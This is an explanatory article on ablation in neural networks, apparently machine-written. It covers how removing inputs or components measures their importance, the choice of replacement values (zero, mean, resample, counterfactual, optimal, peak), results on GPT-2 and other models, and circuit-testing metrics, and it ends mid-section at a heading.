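# Ablation in neural networks: testing what a model uses, and training it to cope with missing features

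## What ablation is and what it is used for

In machine learning, ablation means replacing part of a model's input or internal computation with a value that carries less or no information about the current case, and observing how the output changes. Researchers use it to find out which parts of a trained neural network matter for a task. Engineers apply it at random during training so that the model depends less on any single input. They also use it before deploying a model to learn how large its errors become when a sensor fails or a customer leaves half a form blank. The word comes from medicine, where it means the removal of tissue.

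### How a network computes

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps. It takes in numbers that describe the case, such as the brightness of each pixel or a temperature reading. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer produces the prediction. The basic step is a weighted sum. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a single unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs 2, −1 and 3 by −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4 and adds the results to get −2.0. A fixed function then turns −2.0 into about 0.12, which goes on to the next layer. The multipliers are the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The 0.12 is an activation, a value that the network computes anew for each input.

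The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, such as the square of its distance from the true answer. Training makes many small changes to the weights, each calculated to lower the loss on a batch of examples with known answers.

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through all the layers. An attention head is a component that gathers information from the current token and earlier ones and adds its result to the current token's stream. The transformer's other layers work on one token at a time and also add their results to its stream, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that researchers can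 examine one head's contribution separately because the stream is a sum. Researchers ablate a head by removing its contribution or replacing it with a standard one, and every later layer then computes from the altered sum.

A component, such as an attention head, has a definite place in the network's architecture. The term "feature" is less precise. It can mean an input variable, such as a temperature reading, or a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as whether a noun is plural. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls features of the second kind "hypotheses about variables used by the model", and ablation is one way to test such a hypothesis.

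### The ablation effect

The ablation effect is the loss with the part removed minus the loss with the part intact. Merrick (2019), in *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, measures the importance of input features by such a change in average loss. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, do the same for internal components and require that the ablation directly change only that component's value. Later activations still change because the network computes them from that value.

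A linear model, which consists of a single weighted sum, is small enough to work by hand. Suppose a café predicts how many iced drinks it will sell in an hour from three inputs: thermometer A on the counter, thermometer B by the door, and T, the number of tables booked. Each input counts from its own average, so that 0 means "as usual". Training has produced this rule:

prediction = 10 + 3A + 1B + 2T

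One afternoon both thermometers read two degrees above average and the café has one more booking than usual. The prediction is 10 + 6 + 2 + 2 = 20, where 6, 2 and 2 are the three features' contributions, each a weight times a value. The café sells 21 drinks, so the squared error is 1.

Setting A to 0, its average, lowers the prediction to 14 and raises the loss from 1 to 49, so the ablation effect of A is 48. Ablating B gives a prediction of 18 and a loss of 9, an effect of 8, and ablating T gives the same result. A contributes three times as much as B to the prediction but has six times the effect, because squaring magnifies large errors. If A equalled its average on a particular afternoon, ablating it would change nothing. Researchers therefore average the effect over many inputs, and the result is specific to those inputs and that method of replacement. The replacement can be zero, an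 average or a value from another input, and the choice can change the result considerably.

Researchers must also choose what to compare the ablated model's prediction with. Li and Janson use the intact model's prediction, since they aim to explain the model, and mention the true answer as a common alternative. By their standard, the effects in the café are 36, 4 and 4. The results under the two standards can differ when the intact model is wrong. If the café had sold only 17 drinks, the intact model's loss against the true answer would have been 9 and the loss without B only 1, so removing B would have improved the prediction, with an effect of −8. A removal can never help when measured against the intact model's prediction, because the intact model's loss is then zero.

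Removing a unit can make a network better at part of its task. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed single units from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Removing one of them cut overall accuracy by 25.4 percentage points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7%. They suspect a trade-off in training, where the network gets a few digits wrong but many others right.

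### Three uses of one operation

In the digit classifier example, ablation measures how much a particular trained model's output depends on a particular part. The network took in 784 pixels, had two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and reached 94.64% accuracy on 10,000 test images. Meyes and colleagues disabled one unit at a time by setting its incoming weights to zero, left all the other weights as they were after training, and ran the same test images again. Disabling one unit in the first layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, with most of the 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s misclassified. Four of the 20 units in that layer made hardly any difference when disabled; one of them lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

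Ablation can be used during training to produce a different model. *The Penalty Imposed by Ablated Data Augmentation* (Liu, Najmi and Sundararajan, 2020) describes a simple version. The method repeatedly draws a random example from the training data, replaces each feature by its average with probability λ (the ablation rate), and keeps the answer unchanged, until there is a large new training set. Dropout, the best-known related method, sets randomly chosen inputs or units to zero. The form of the model stays fixed while training changes the weights, and the experimenter wants to know which weights result when any feature may be missing from any example. The ablation stops when training ends.

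The third use is a test of a model whose inputs may go missing. The weights are fixed, as in a measurement, but the removals have to imitate real faults. They should remove the inputs that tend to fail together, about as often as those inputs fail, and substitute whatever value the system will actually receive. A dead thermometer, for example, might report zero or repeat its last reading. The loss should be measured against the true answer, not the intact model's output, because the café needs accurate predictions of drinks sold. The loss under the fault also matters more than the ablation effect. A model whose loss goes from 1 to 25 when a sensor dies is a better choice than one whose loss goes from 20 to 30, even though the first model's ablation effect is 24 and the second's is only 10.

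### Two thermometers in one room

Thermometers A and B hang in the same room and almost always agree. Their readings are correlated: whoever knows one can predict the other. A rule that puts weight 4 on A and 0 on B therefore makes nearly the same predictions as one that puts 2 on each, and ordinary training data can barely tell them apart. The ablation effects are another matter. For the same afternoon, with 21 drinks sold:

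| Weights on A and B | Prediction, intact | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 3 and 1 | 20 | 48 | 8 | 80 |
| 2 and 2 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 80 |

When ablation is used for measurement, the effect of removing B can be anything from 0 to 80 in models that predict equally well. An effect of 0 describes one set of weights and is not evidence that temperature is irrelevant to iced drinks or that B is a bad thermometer. Removing A alone also creates a combination that never occurs in the café, with one thermometer reading its average and the other reading two degrees above it. A linear rule can handle this, but in a deep network the later layers may receive values unlike any they received in training, and some of the extra loss may come from the unusual input rather than the missing information. Pochinkov, Pasero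 and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, expect both kinds of damage whenever someone ablates a neuron.

Ablation works as a treatment when features are correlated. If A is missing from half of the damaged examples and B from the other half, the average effect is 40 for the 4-and-0 rule, 28 for 3-and-1 and 24 for 2-and-2. Training on these examples therefore favours the even split, which complete data don't favour over the other two rules. Liu and colleagues show that the same holds for linear models in general. When two features are almost perfectly correlated, the penalty from mean ablation is lowest if both contribute equally. They call this desirable for robustness, and the table supports that view as long as only one thermometer fails.

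The last column shows the limit of that protection. Every rule does equally badly when both thermometers fail, and they will fail together if they share a power supply. Someone who tested the even split by removing one input at a time would find 24 for each and might expect 48 for the pair, but the true figure is 80.

Meyes and colleagues found a similar pattern in their digit classifier, where removing two units together did more harm than the two single removals combined. They had removed units in pairs to look for redundancy, meaning that the same information reaches the output by more than one route. Redundancy is a plausible explanation, but the excess harm alone does not establish it. In the 3-and-1 rule, removing A together with the table bookings, which are unrelated to the temperature, also raises the error by 80, while removing each separately raises it by a total of 56. That excess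 comes entirely from squaring the error. Accuracy could also produce an excess without redundancy, because it isn't linear either and counts each digit as simply right or wrong.

### From lesion studies to the "ablation study"

Lesion studies in neuroscience used the same reasoning before computers existed. If damage to a brain region leads to a deficit in a behaviour, neuroscientists infer that the region helps produce that behaviour (*Causal Abstraction*, 2023). Some of these experiments removed tissue on purpose. Meyes and colleagues cite work in which removing the cochlea from newborn cats helped to show how early in life the brain compares the sound arriving at the two ears.

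*Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) credits Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, with bringing the word "ablation" into the study of technical systems. Newell was writing in the mid-1970s about speech recognition programs built from many separate sources of knowledge. Engineers had designed every part of these programs but still could not tell how much each part contributed, so he proposed removing parts and observing the performance. The method requires a system that still runs with a part missing, because if every removal crashes the system, every part looks equally vital.

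Machine learning researchers then began using the word somewhat differently. In most papers, they use an "ablation study" to defend a design. They remove a module or a preprocessing step, retrain the whole system without it, and show that the result is worse. Google defines ablation this way in the full version of its glossary. In its example, a classifier with ten features reaches 88% precision; if precision falls to 55% after retraining on nine, the tenth was probably important. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018), which was inspired by neuroscience, described existing ablation studies of neural networks as mostly changes to structure or implementation, and proposed removing parts of networks to find how they organise information. This is now routine in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists "knockout" as another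 name for the technique.

Ablation is appealing partly because it goes beyond showing that information is present and tests whether the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers between 2016 and 2019 catalogued much of what can be extracted from a network's activations, and it urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information. In the 4-and-0 rule, for example, thermometer B's reading is an input but has no influence on the prediction.

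Retraining a model without a feature measures something different from removing the feature from the finished model. With the café's even split, removing B from the finished model raises the loss by 24. If the model is trained again without B, A takes over the whole weight of 4 and the loss hardly changes. The café can use the retrained result to decide whether it needs to buy a second thermometer, but not to learn how the model it already runs uses the one by the door.

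Real networks show a similar gap. DETR is a transformer that finds and labels objects in photographs. When its designers removed all the blocks of its encoder, the part that processes the image first, and trained the network without them, its mean average precision, a standard score for object detection, fell by 3.9 points. Hütten and colleagues instead set a random half of the encoder's attention weights to zero in the finished network. The score for how well its boxes fit the objects fell by 39 points, and the score for labelling them fell by 29. These scores are not exactly comparable with mean average precision, but a difference of that size is what one would expect if a network copes much better without a part when it has been trained without it. Meyes and colleagues removed up to 80% of the filters in one layer of VGG-19, a large image classifier, and found that a single round of further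 training restored most of the lost accuracy.

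## Choosing what replaces the removed part

In the café's rule, an average reading replaced the missing thermometer reading. That was sensible because the rule was a plain weighted sum, but substitutes cause more problems in deep networks. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output. Anyone who ablates an attention head therefore has to choose a replacement for its output, and the rise in loss reflects both the replacement value and the missing information.

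### Five replacement values

Let a(x) be the value of a component on input x. It may be one number, such as a neuron's activation, or a list of numbers, such as the output of an attention head. Let M(x) be the intact model's output, and M(x; v) the output when someone sets the component to v and lets the model compute everything after it as usual. The gap is then

gap = average over inputs x of the loss between M(x; v) and M(x)

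This is the ablation effect by Li and Janson's standard. The common methods differ only in v.

| Method | Value v that replaces a(x) | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Later layers respond to 0 as "no information" |
| Mean ablation | The average of a(x′) over a reference set of inputs x′ | The average is a neutral value for later layers |
| Resample ablation | a(x′), with x′ drawn at random and independently of x | A value from an unrelated input does no harm of its own |
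| Counterfactual ablation | a(π(x)), where π(x) is a copy of x with the studied property changed | Such a copy exists and differs in nothing else that matters |
| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant v with the smallest gap | A search can find a*, and a* doesn't bring out abilities that the intact model never uses |

Zero is the simplest replacement but generally the hardest to justify. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for its main experiments but calls it arbitrary, since nothing in training makes zero a neutral value. Models trained with zeros or averages in place of real values are an exception, because their later layers have learned to handle these replacements.

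*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the difference between zero and mean ablation precise by splitting a head's output into two parts:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output and δ(x) is its departure from that average on input x. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Suppose a head adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream for every text. Its output carries no information about the text, so mean ablation gives a gap of zero. Zero ablation may still do serious damage, because the later layers were trained with that constant always present.

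Some researchers add random noise to a(x) instead of replacing it. The component then still carries some information about the input.

### One unit, several gaps

A nonlinear example shows how far apart the methods can be. Suppose the café sells extra hot drinks on cold days and extra iced drinks on hot ones. Inside a network that predicts its sales, one unit holds the temperature, on a scale where the four equally common kinds of day are 1, 3, 5 and 7. The network then computes

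extra drinks = (a − 4)²

which gives 9, 1, 1 and 9. The loss is the squared difference from these intact predictions.

Zero ablation sets a to 0, which is colder than any day at the café, and the prediction is 16 every day. The squared errors are 49, 225, 225 and 49, so the gap is 137. Mean ablation sets a to 4, a mild temperature that also never occurs. The prediction is 0, the squared errors are 81, 1, 1 and 81, and the gap is 41. Resample ablation inserts the temperature of a randomly chosen day. The prediction is right half the time and off by 8 the other half, a squared error of 64, so the gap is 32.

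The best constant does much better than any of these. If a is about 6.24, the network predicts 5 extra drinks every day, which is the average of its intact predictions. It is then off by 4 each time, and the gap is 16. For any constant in this example, the gap works out as

gap = 16 + (prediction − 5)²

The 16 is the error from not knowing what kind of day it is. The other term depends only on the number the experimenter inserts, and is 25 for the mean and 121 for zero. Resampling adds 16 on average, because about half the time it inserts a value that strongly indicates the wrong kind of day.

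Another weakness of zero ablation is that its score depends partly on which temperature the network happens to represent as zero. An equivalent network could store the temperature as a − 4 and skip the later subtraction. Its predictions would be identical on every input, but zero ablation would now insert the value for a mild day, and the gap would fall from 137 to 41. The mean, resample and optimal gaps would not change.

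Li and Janson show that no constant gives a smaller gap than the mean if the loss is squared error and the output is linear in the component, with a slope that doesn't vary with the component's value. The first café rule meets these conditions. Here the squaring step violates them, since the average of 1, 3, 5 and 7 is a poor guide to the average of 9, 1, 1 and 9.

Counterfactual ablation can give two different results for the same unit, both correct, because different pairings test different properties. Suppose each day is paired with the equally extreme day on the other side, so that 1 swaps with 7 and 3 with 5. The predictions don't change and the gap is 0, so the network doesn't use whether a day is cold or hot. Pairing 1 with 3 and 5 with 7 instead keeps cold days cold and hot days hot but changes how extreme they are. Every prediction is then off by 8 and the gap is 64, so the network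 does use how extreme a day is.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson ask how well a trained model could have done the task without a given component. Answering this requires a replacement that carries no information about the input, which means it must be statistically independent of the input. They call such an ablation total. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are all total. Adding noise is a partial ablation, because some information about the original value remains. Counterfactual ablation is also partial, because the matched input shares most of its content with the original.

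A replacement can do damage in two ways, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that later layers would have used. Every total ablation method deletes all of this information, so the methods cannot differ in deletion. Spoofing is the insertion of wrong information. The inserted value may make the model respond as if to a different input, as when resampling makes it treat a very cold day as a cool one. The value may also conflict with information from the remaining components, producing later activations unlike any that occurred in training.

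Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. It gives the correct label a probability of 1 on each input. If the component's information disappeared, a sensible model would give each label a probability of one half. The loss, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the usual measure of distance between two sets of probabilities), would be the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. In half of all trials, resample ablation would insert the value from the other input, which is a value the component normally produces.

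The usual complaint about ablation, that it creates off-distribution activations, is too blunt. The other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of any one of them, so almost every replacement produces a combination that did not occur in the model's training. Some of those combinations are harmless because later layers process the new value just as they did the old one, while even an entirely normal value can be misleading.

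For input features, researchers have tried to avoid odd combinations by drawing the replacement from the values the feature takes given the current values of the other features. Li and Janson cite work that fills in a removed pixel from the patch around it. In the café with two thermometers, this method would replace A's reading with a value close to B's, and the prediction would barely change. The result would show how little A adds to B, but not that the 3-and-1 rule puts most of its weight on A. The method is of little use for internal components. If the neighbouring neurons nearly determine a neuron's value, a replacement drawn to fit them will be almost the same as the original value.

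### Why the best constant gives the smallest gap

Two total ablations of a component delete the same information, so if one leaves the model with a smaller loss, removing the component cannot explain all of the larger loss. For optimal ablation, Li and Janson therefore look for the smallest increase in loss that any total ablation can produce, and prove that replacing the component's output with some constant achieves it.

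Let g(v) be the gap when the same value v replaces the component on every input. Any total ablation inserts some value V, which is fixed for zero and mean ablation and random for resample ablation. V is independent of the input, so among the trials in which V happens to equal v, the inputs have the same distribution as always. The average loss in those trials is g(v). The gap of the whole method is then an average of such terms, and since a* is by definition the value that makes g smallest,

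gap of any total ablation = average of g(V) ≥ g(a*) = optimal gap

An average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. In the café example, resample ablation averages g over the four temperatures. Since g is 32 at each temperature, the average is also 32, twice the value of 16 at the optimal constant.

The proof assumes that V is independent of the input, so it doesn't cover counterfactual ablation. Swapping cold and hot days gave a gap of 0, below the optimal 16, because the inserted value still indicated how extreme the day was.

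Any gap beyond the optimal one is therefore due to spoofing, since a* withholds just as much information but raises the loss less. The optimal gap may also include some spoofing, as Li and Janson acknowledge. If a component always conveys something strong and exact, it may have no neutral value, and even the best constant will then mislead the rest of the network. So the optimal gap is best read as an upper limit on the damage from deletion.

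There is also no formula for a*. The search for it starts from the mean and adjusts the constant in small steps that lower the gap, using the same kind of procedure that trains the weights. It may stop short of the true minimum, so a published "optimal" gap can be somewhat too large.

### The test on GPT-2-small

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They used the indirect object identification task, in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John", the name that appears only once. The task is a convenient test case because interpretability researchers have studied how GPT-2-small does it more closely than almost any other behaviour.

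They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and its 12 feed-forward blocks, the layers that process each token separately. For counterfactual ablation, they took the replacement activations from the same sentence with different, randomly chosen names. Because only the names differ, the inserted activations fit their surroundings.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
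| Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Average gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 | 1 |

For the median component, the inserted value accounted for about nine tenths of the gap under zero ablation, two thirds under mean ablation, and more than four fifths under resample ablation. Treating any of these gaps as the amount of information lost would overestimate that amount several times over.

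Inflated gaps would matter less if every component's gap grew by the same factor, since the order of importance would stay the same. The rank correlations measure how closely each method's ordering of the 156 components matches the counterfactual ordering, with 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Zero ablation matches only loosely, with a correlation of 0.590. Mean and resample ablation do clearly better, and optimal ablation comes closest.

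Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the standard for comparison because matched sentences limit the clash between inserted and remaining information. This is reasonable, but counterfactual ablation is also flawed because it inserts definite wrong names. The gaps in the table may reflect this. The optimal and counterfactual gaps are close for the median component, yet the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. A minority of components must account for the difference, presumably those that carry the names. The correlation of 0.907 is therefore evidence that optimal ablation agrees with the most careful of the older methods on one small model and one artificial task.

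Counterfactual ablation also requires a second input that matches the first token for token. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later token by one place, so the inserted activation for "city" would replace the one for "in". Swapping two sentences in a set of directions causes the same problem, as does a misspelling that splits one word into several tokens.

Mismatched tokens are also a problem for resample ablation, and the severity depends on the reference set. The prompts about Mary and John follow several sentence patterns, so a randomly chosen prompt may differ from the original at nearly every position. In another common test, the model completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Those prompts all follow one pattern, and Li and Janson found resampling much less damaging on them.

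They also tried using optimal constants to locate where GPT-2-XL, a larger model of the same family, retrieves facts. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the model should answer "Paris". The standard procedure damages the words that name the subject, then restores one group of components to its original values and records how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. Earlier work used random noise to damage the words. Over many such prompts, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, and an optimal constant lowered it to 8.7%.

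The constant also produced a clearer contrast between layers. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the loss with the constant, compared with 20.2% for the best group of five layers under noise. In the middle of the network, around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise leaves part of the subject's name readable, which may be why the contrast is weaker. Nobody knows from independent evidence where the model stores its facts, so the clearer result isn't necessarily more accurate.

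### Can a fitted constant flatter the model?

Optimal ablation replaces a removed part with the constant that makes the ablated model perform best. For one attention head, this constant is a short list of numbers. But to test a circuit, researchers remove everything outside it and fit constants for most of the network at once. Fitting so many numbers might amount to light retraining. The ablated model could then do the task because the constants push it towards the right answers, even if the circuit has nothing to do with the task.

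Li and Janson reply that the constants are the same for every input, so they cannot vary with who gave the apple to whom, and that they add no new computation to the network. In the experiment on facts, Li and Janson fitted the constants on 60% of the prompts and measured the effect on the other 40%, which rules out simple memorisation of the test cases.

They also tested whether the constants could produce the behaviour on their own. If so, a circuit made of randomly chosen connections should do well once its constants are fitted. On indirect objects, random circuits had an average loss of 2.723, compared with 0.176 for a circuit of similar size found by a search. On the task with years, the losses were 0.900 and 0.029. The circuits found by the search clearly have something that random circuits lack. Fitting did help the random circuits, whose loss on indirect objects was 4.529 with mean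 ablation. They were fitted for only 200 rounds, compared with 10,000 in a full run, but a check on a smaller sample suggested that more rounds would have made little difference.

A related worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that the best constant might activate a mechanism that the intact model has but doesn't use for this task. The ablated model would then perform well by using that mechanism, and the gap would understate how much the intact model relies on the removed part. Li and Janson raise this possibility but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But GPT-2-small has backup heads for this very task, which partly take over when other heads are missing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) is about finding them. A small optimal gap therefore shows that the model could manage without the component, but not that it normally does.

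### Peak ablation

In the same year, Pochinkov and colleagues proposed a constant that needs no fitting. They looked at how often neurons in attention heads take each value. For most neurons, the values cluster symmetrically around zero, which would explain why zero and mean ablation often work fairly well. For a minority, the values cluster elsewhere or form two separate clusters. They hypothesize that each neuron takes a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that a replacement adds more noise the further it is from that default.

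Peak ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. The experimenter sorts the neuron's activations into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest one. This can help when the activations form two clusters, because the mean can fall in the empty stretch between them, while the peak is always a value the neuron often takes. In the café example, if very hot days were slightly more common than the others, the peak would be 7 and the gap would be about 32, which is smaller than the 41 for the mean but still twice the optimum.

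Pochinkov and colleagues removed randomly chosen attention neurons from four models, a tenth at a time, and measured accuracy after each step. The language model Mistral 7B originally predicted 60.05% of next tokens correctly on their test text. With half the neurons removed, its accuracy was 51.30% using peak ablation, 49.71% using the mean and 48.03% using zero. In a model that classifies images, the differences between the three methods were smaller than the variation between runs. In RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, peak ablation did slightly better with half the neurons removed, but with 90% removed its accuracy was 6.37%, compared with 11.20% for zero.

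Resampling was usually far worse, and left Mistral with between 17.93% and 27.01% at the halfway point. The replacement values came from strings of random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model, which is harsher than drawing them from another sentence in the same task. The experiment didn't include optimal ablation, but Li and Janson's proof implies that no peak value can have a smaller gap than the best constant on the same inputs and loss. The reason to use the peak is that finding it takes little computation.

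### Which findings depend on the choice

Recent work suggests which conclusions hold when the method changes. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use separate sets of neurons for different kinds of thinking. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons that seemed to matter most, then ablated those neurons while the model worked on a different task. If the neurons are specialised, accuracy should fall more when the two tasks come from the same domain.

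The main experiments used counterfactual ablation on six models. Han and colleagues avoided zero ablation because zero lies outside the normal range of activations and can lower performance for reasons unrelated to what the neurons do. They repeated the test with mean and zero ablation on one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on other tasks from the same domain and on tasks from different domains.

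| Domain of the ablated neurons | Counterfactual: same / different | Mean: same / different | Zero: same / different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Accuracy falls more within the domain in every row and under every method. Han and colleagues also ran the reverse comparison, ablating neurons from other domains and measuring the damage to a domain's own tasks. The pattern held there too, although the comparison for social reasoning under counterfactual ablation was not statistically significant. The claim that the neurons are specialised therefore doesn't depend on one choice of replacement.

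The size of the effect depends on the replacement method. Ablating physical reasoning neurons lowers the score by 14.9 points under one method and 1.8 under another. Setting neurons to zero does more damage than setting them to their mean for language and physical reasoning, but less for formal and social reasoning.

Counterfactual ablation produced the largest drops here, but on indirect objects its average gap was smaller than those of zero, mean and resample ablation. The matched inputs explain much of the difference. Li and Janson substituted random names, which mostly don't point to any of the possible answers. Han and colleagues used inputs with a different correct answer, such as a singular subject in place of a plural one, which pushed the model towards a particular mistake. They also chose the neurons using a score that estimates the effect of this swap, which would favour counterfactual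 ablation further.

Other results also show stable patterns but unstable effect sizes. *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first layer's feed-forward block was the most important part of GPT-2-small for recalling facts, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from another input, but the size of the effects depended on the method. In *Through the Looking Glass*, results from three replacement values agreed to within seven percentage points when the experimenters replaced a set of components, but differed by thirty when they replaced everything except that set. Replacing more components creates more opportunities for spoofing, so scores for whole circuits need particular care.

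Finer distinctions depend more on the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how well the effect of ablating one head at a time identifies GPT-2-small's backup heads, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Zero ablation scored 0.603, resampling 0.691 and mean ablation 0.753. The choice can even change which research methods appear to work well. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared methods that estimate the importance of many components at once. Some did well when the test inserted values from another input but much worse when it inserted zeros.

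In a hobbyist's experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, zero ablation and mean ablation gave different results for which attention head mattered. The experimenter wanted to find which head in layer 12 drove a feature that activates the second time a word or phrase occurs within a short stretch of text. Setting head 3's output to zero cut the feature's activity by 57%, but replacing it with its mean raised the activity by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation came from head 2, an increase of 14%, though zero ablation of that head had almost no effect.

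The split into μ and δ(x) offers one explanation. Head 3's constant output may raise the feature's value on every input, so that the head matters but doesn't signal that a word has been repeated. Zeroing the head may also have disrupted the network in some unrelated way, and the two results alone aren't enough to tell which happened. This was a small experiment on one layer of one model, with artificial test sequences and no resample ablation, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur. The check that exposed this one took very little work, though.

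### A procedure for choosing

The replacement should depend on what the test is meant to find out. An engineer who expects a failed component to output zero should insert zero, even if that value is unnatural, because the later layers will receive it when the component fails. Mean or resample ablation tests whether a model uses the differences in a head's output across prompts. Counterfactual ablation can isolate one property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, if matched inputs exist. The researcher must then decide whether the matched input should be neutral or point to a different answer, since this can change the measured effect severalfold. Optimal ablation shows how well the model could perform without the component. Its constants should be fitted on different inputs from those in the final measurement.

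A large effect is not a good reason to prefer an ablation method. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation on models that reason at length, partly because its experiments tested performance with certain heads completely removed. Zero ablation suits that question. The paper also reports that the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. This is a weaker reason, because some of the contrast under zero ablation could be due to spoofing. The paper accordingly claims only that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

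Anyone who uses a mean should state what was averaged. Li and Janson averaged over 20,000 prompts from the task, separately for each position in the sentence. They pooled the late positions because only the longest prompts reach that far, and an average over a single prompt would reveal information about that prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* used 96 prompts and pooled all positions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averaged over altered versions of the prompts. All three methods are called "mean ablation", but they insert different values. Similarly, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" for what Li and Janson call counterfactual ablation. Giving a formula for the inserted value avoids this confusion.

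Finally, the researcher should repeat the main result with a second method that can go wrong in different ways from the first. Zero and mean ablation don't provide this check for a neuron whose values centre on zero, because they insert nearly the same number and will agree even if that number makes the later layers behave abnormally. Resample ablation is a better second method there because it inserts values the neuron actually takes. If the two methods rank components in the same order but give different effect sizes, the researcher can report the ranking and give the sizes as a range. If they identify different components, the researcher should check whether a constant contribution explains the difference before naming either component as the cause.

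## Running the test and reading a small effect

An ablation test involves other choices besides the replacement value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists five: how finely to divide the network, whether to cut a whole component or only its connection to one later component, which positions in the text to ablate, whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one, and whether to act on the suspected parts or on everything else. The paper compares seven earlier studies of transformers and finds that no two made all the same choices.

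### From single parts to a whole circuit

The researcher first chooses a task, meaning a set of prompts with known answers, and a metric. For the sentences about Mary and John, the usual metric is the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the raw score the model computes for each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The logit difference can change even when the model's answer stays the same. The components' direct contributions to it also add up almost exactly, so if two components work independently, removing both should change it by about the sum of the changes from removing each one alone. This isn't true of accuracy or squared error.

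Next, the researcher ablates each part alone and ranks the parts by their effects. They then ablate parts in groups, since two parts may carry the same information. Once the results suggest a circuit, the researcher ablates everything outside it and checks whether the model still does the task.

Removing twenty heads will hurt almost any task, whichever twenty they are. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* therefore compares each circuit with randomly drawn components from outside it, equal in number and with the same mix of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. It defines

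necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly when intact, 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5.

| Property | What the researcher ablates | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The circuit | Performance falls further than with a random set of equal size |
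| Sufficiency | Everything outside the circuit | The model still does the task |
| Faithfulness | Everything outside the circuit | The output stays close to the intact model's |
| Specificity | The circuit, on this task and on others | This task suffers much more than the others |

Sufficiency and faithfulness come from the same ablation but can differ. A circuit that does the task better than the whole model is sufficient, but it isn't fully faithful. For indirect objects, the usual score is

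faithfulness = 100% × logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated / logit difference of the intact model

A negative score means that the circuit prefers the wrong name.

Some researchers instead give the model an altered prompt, insert the circuit's activations from the original prompt, and check whether the original answer returns. Miller and colleagues point out that this is a less strict test, because the inserted activations can also carry the original information through connections outside the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit prevents this.

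### How far the procedure moves the score

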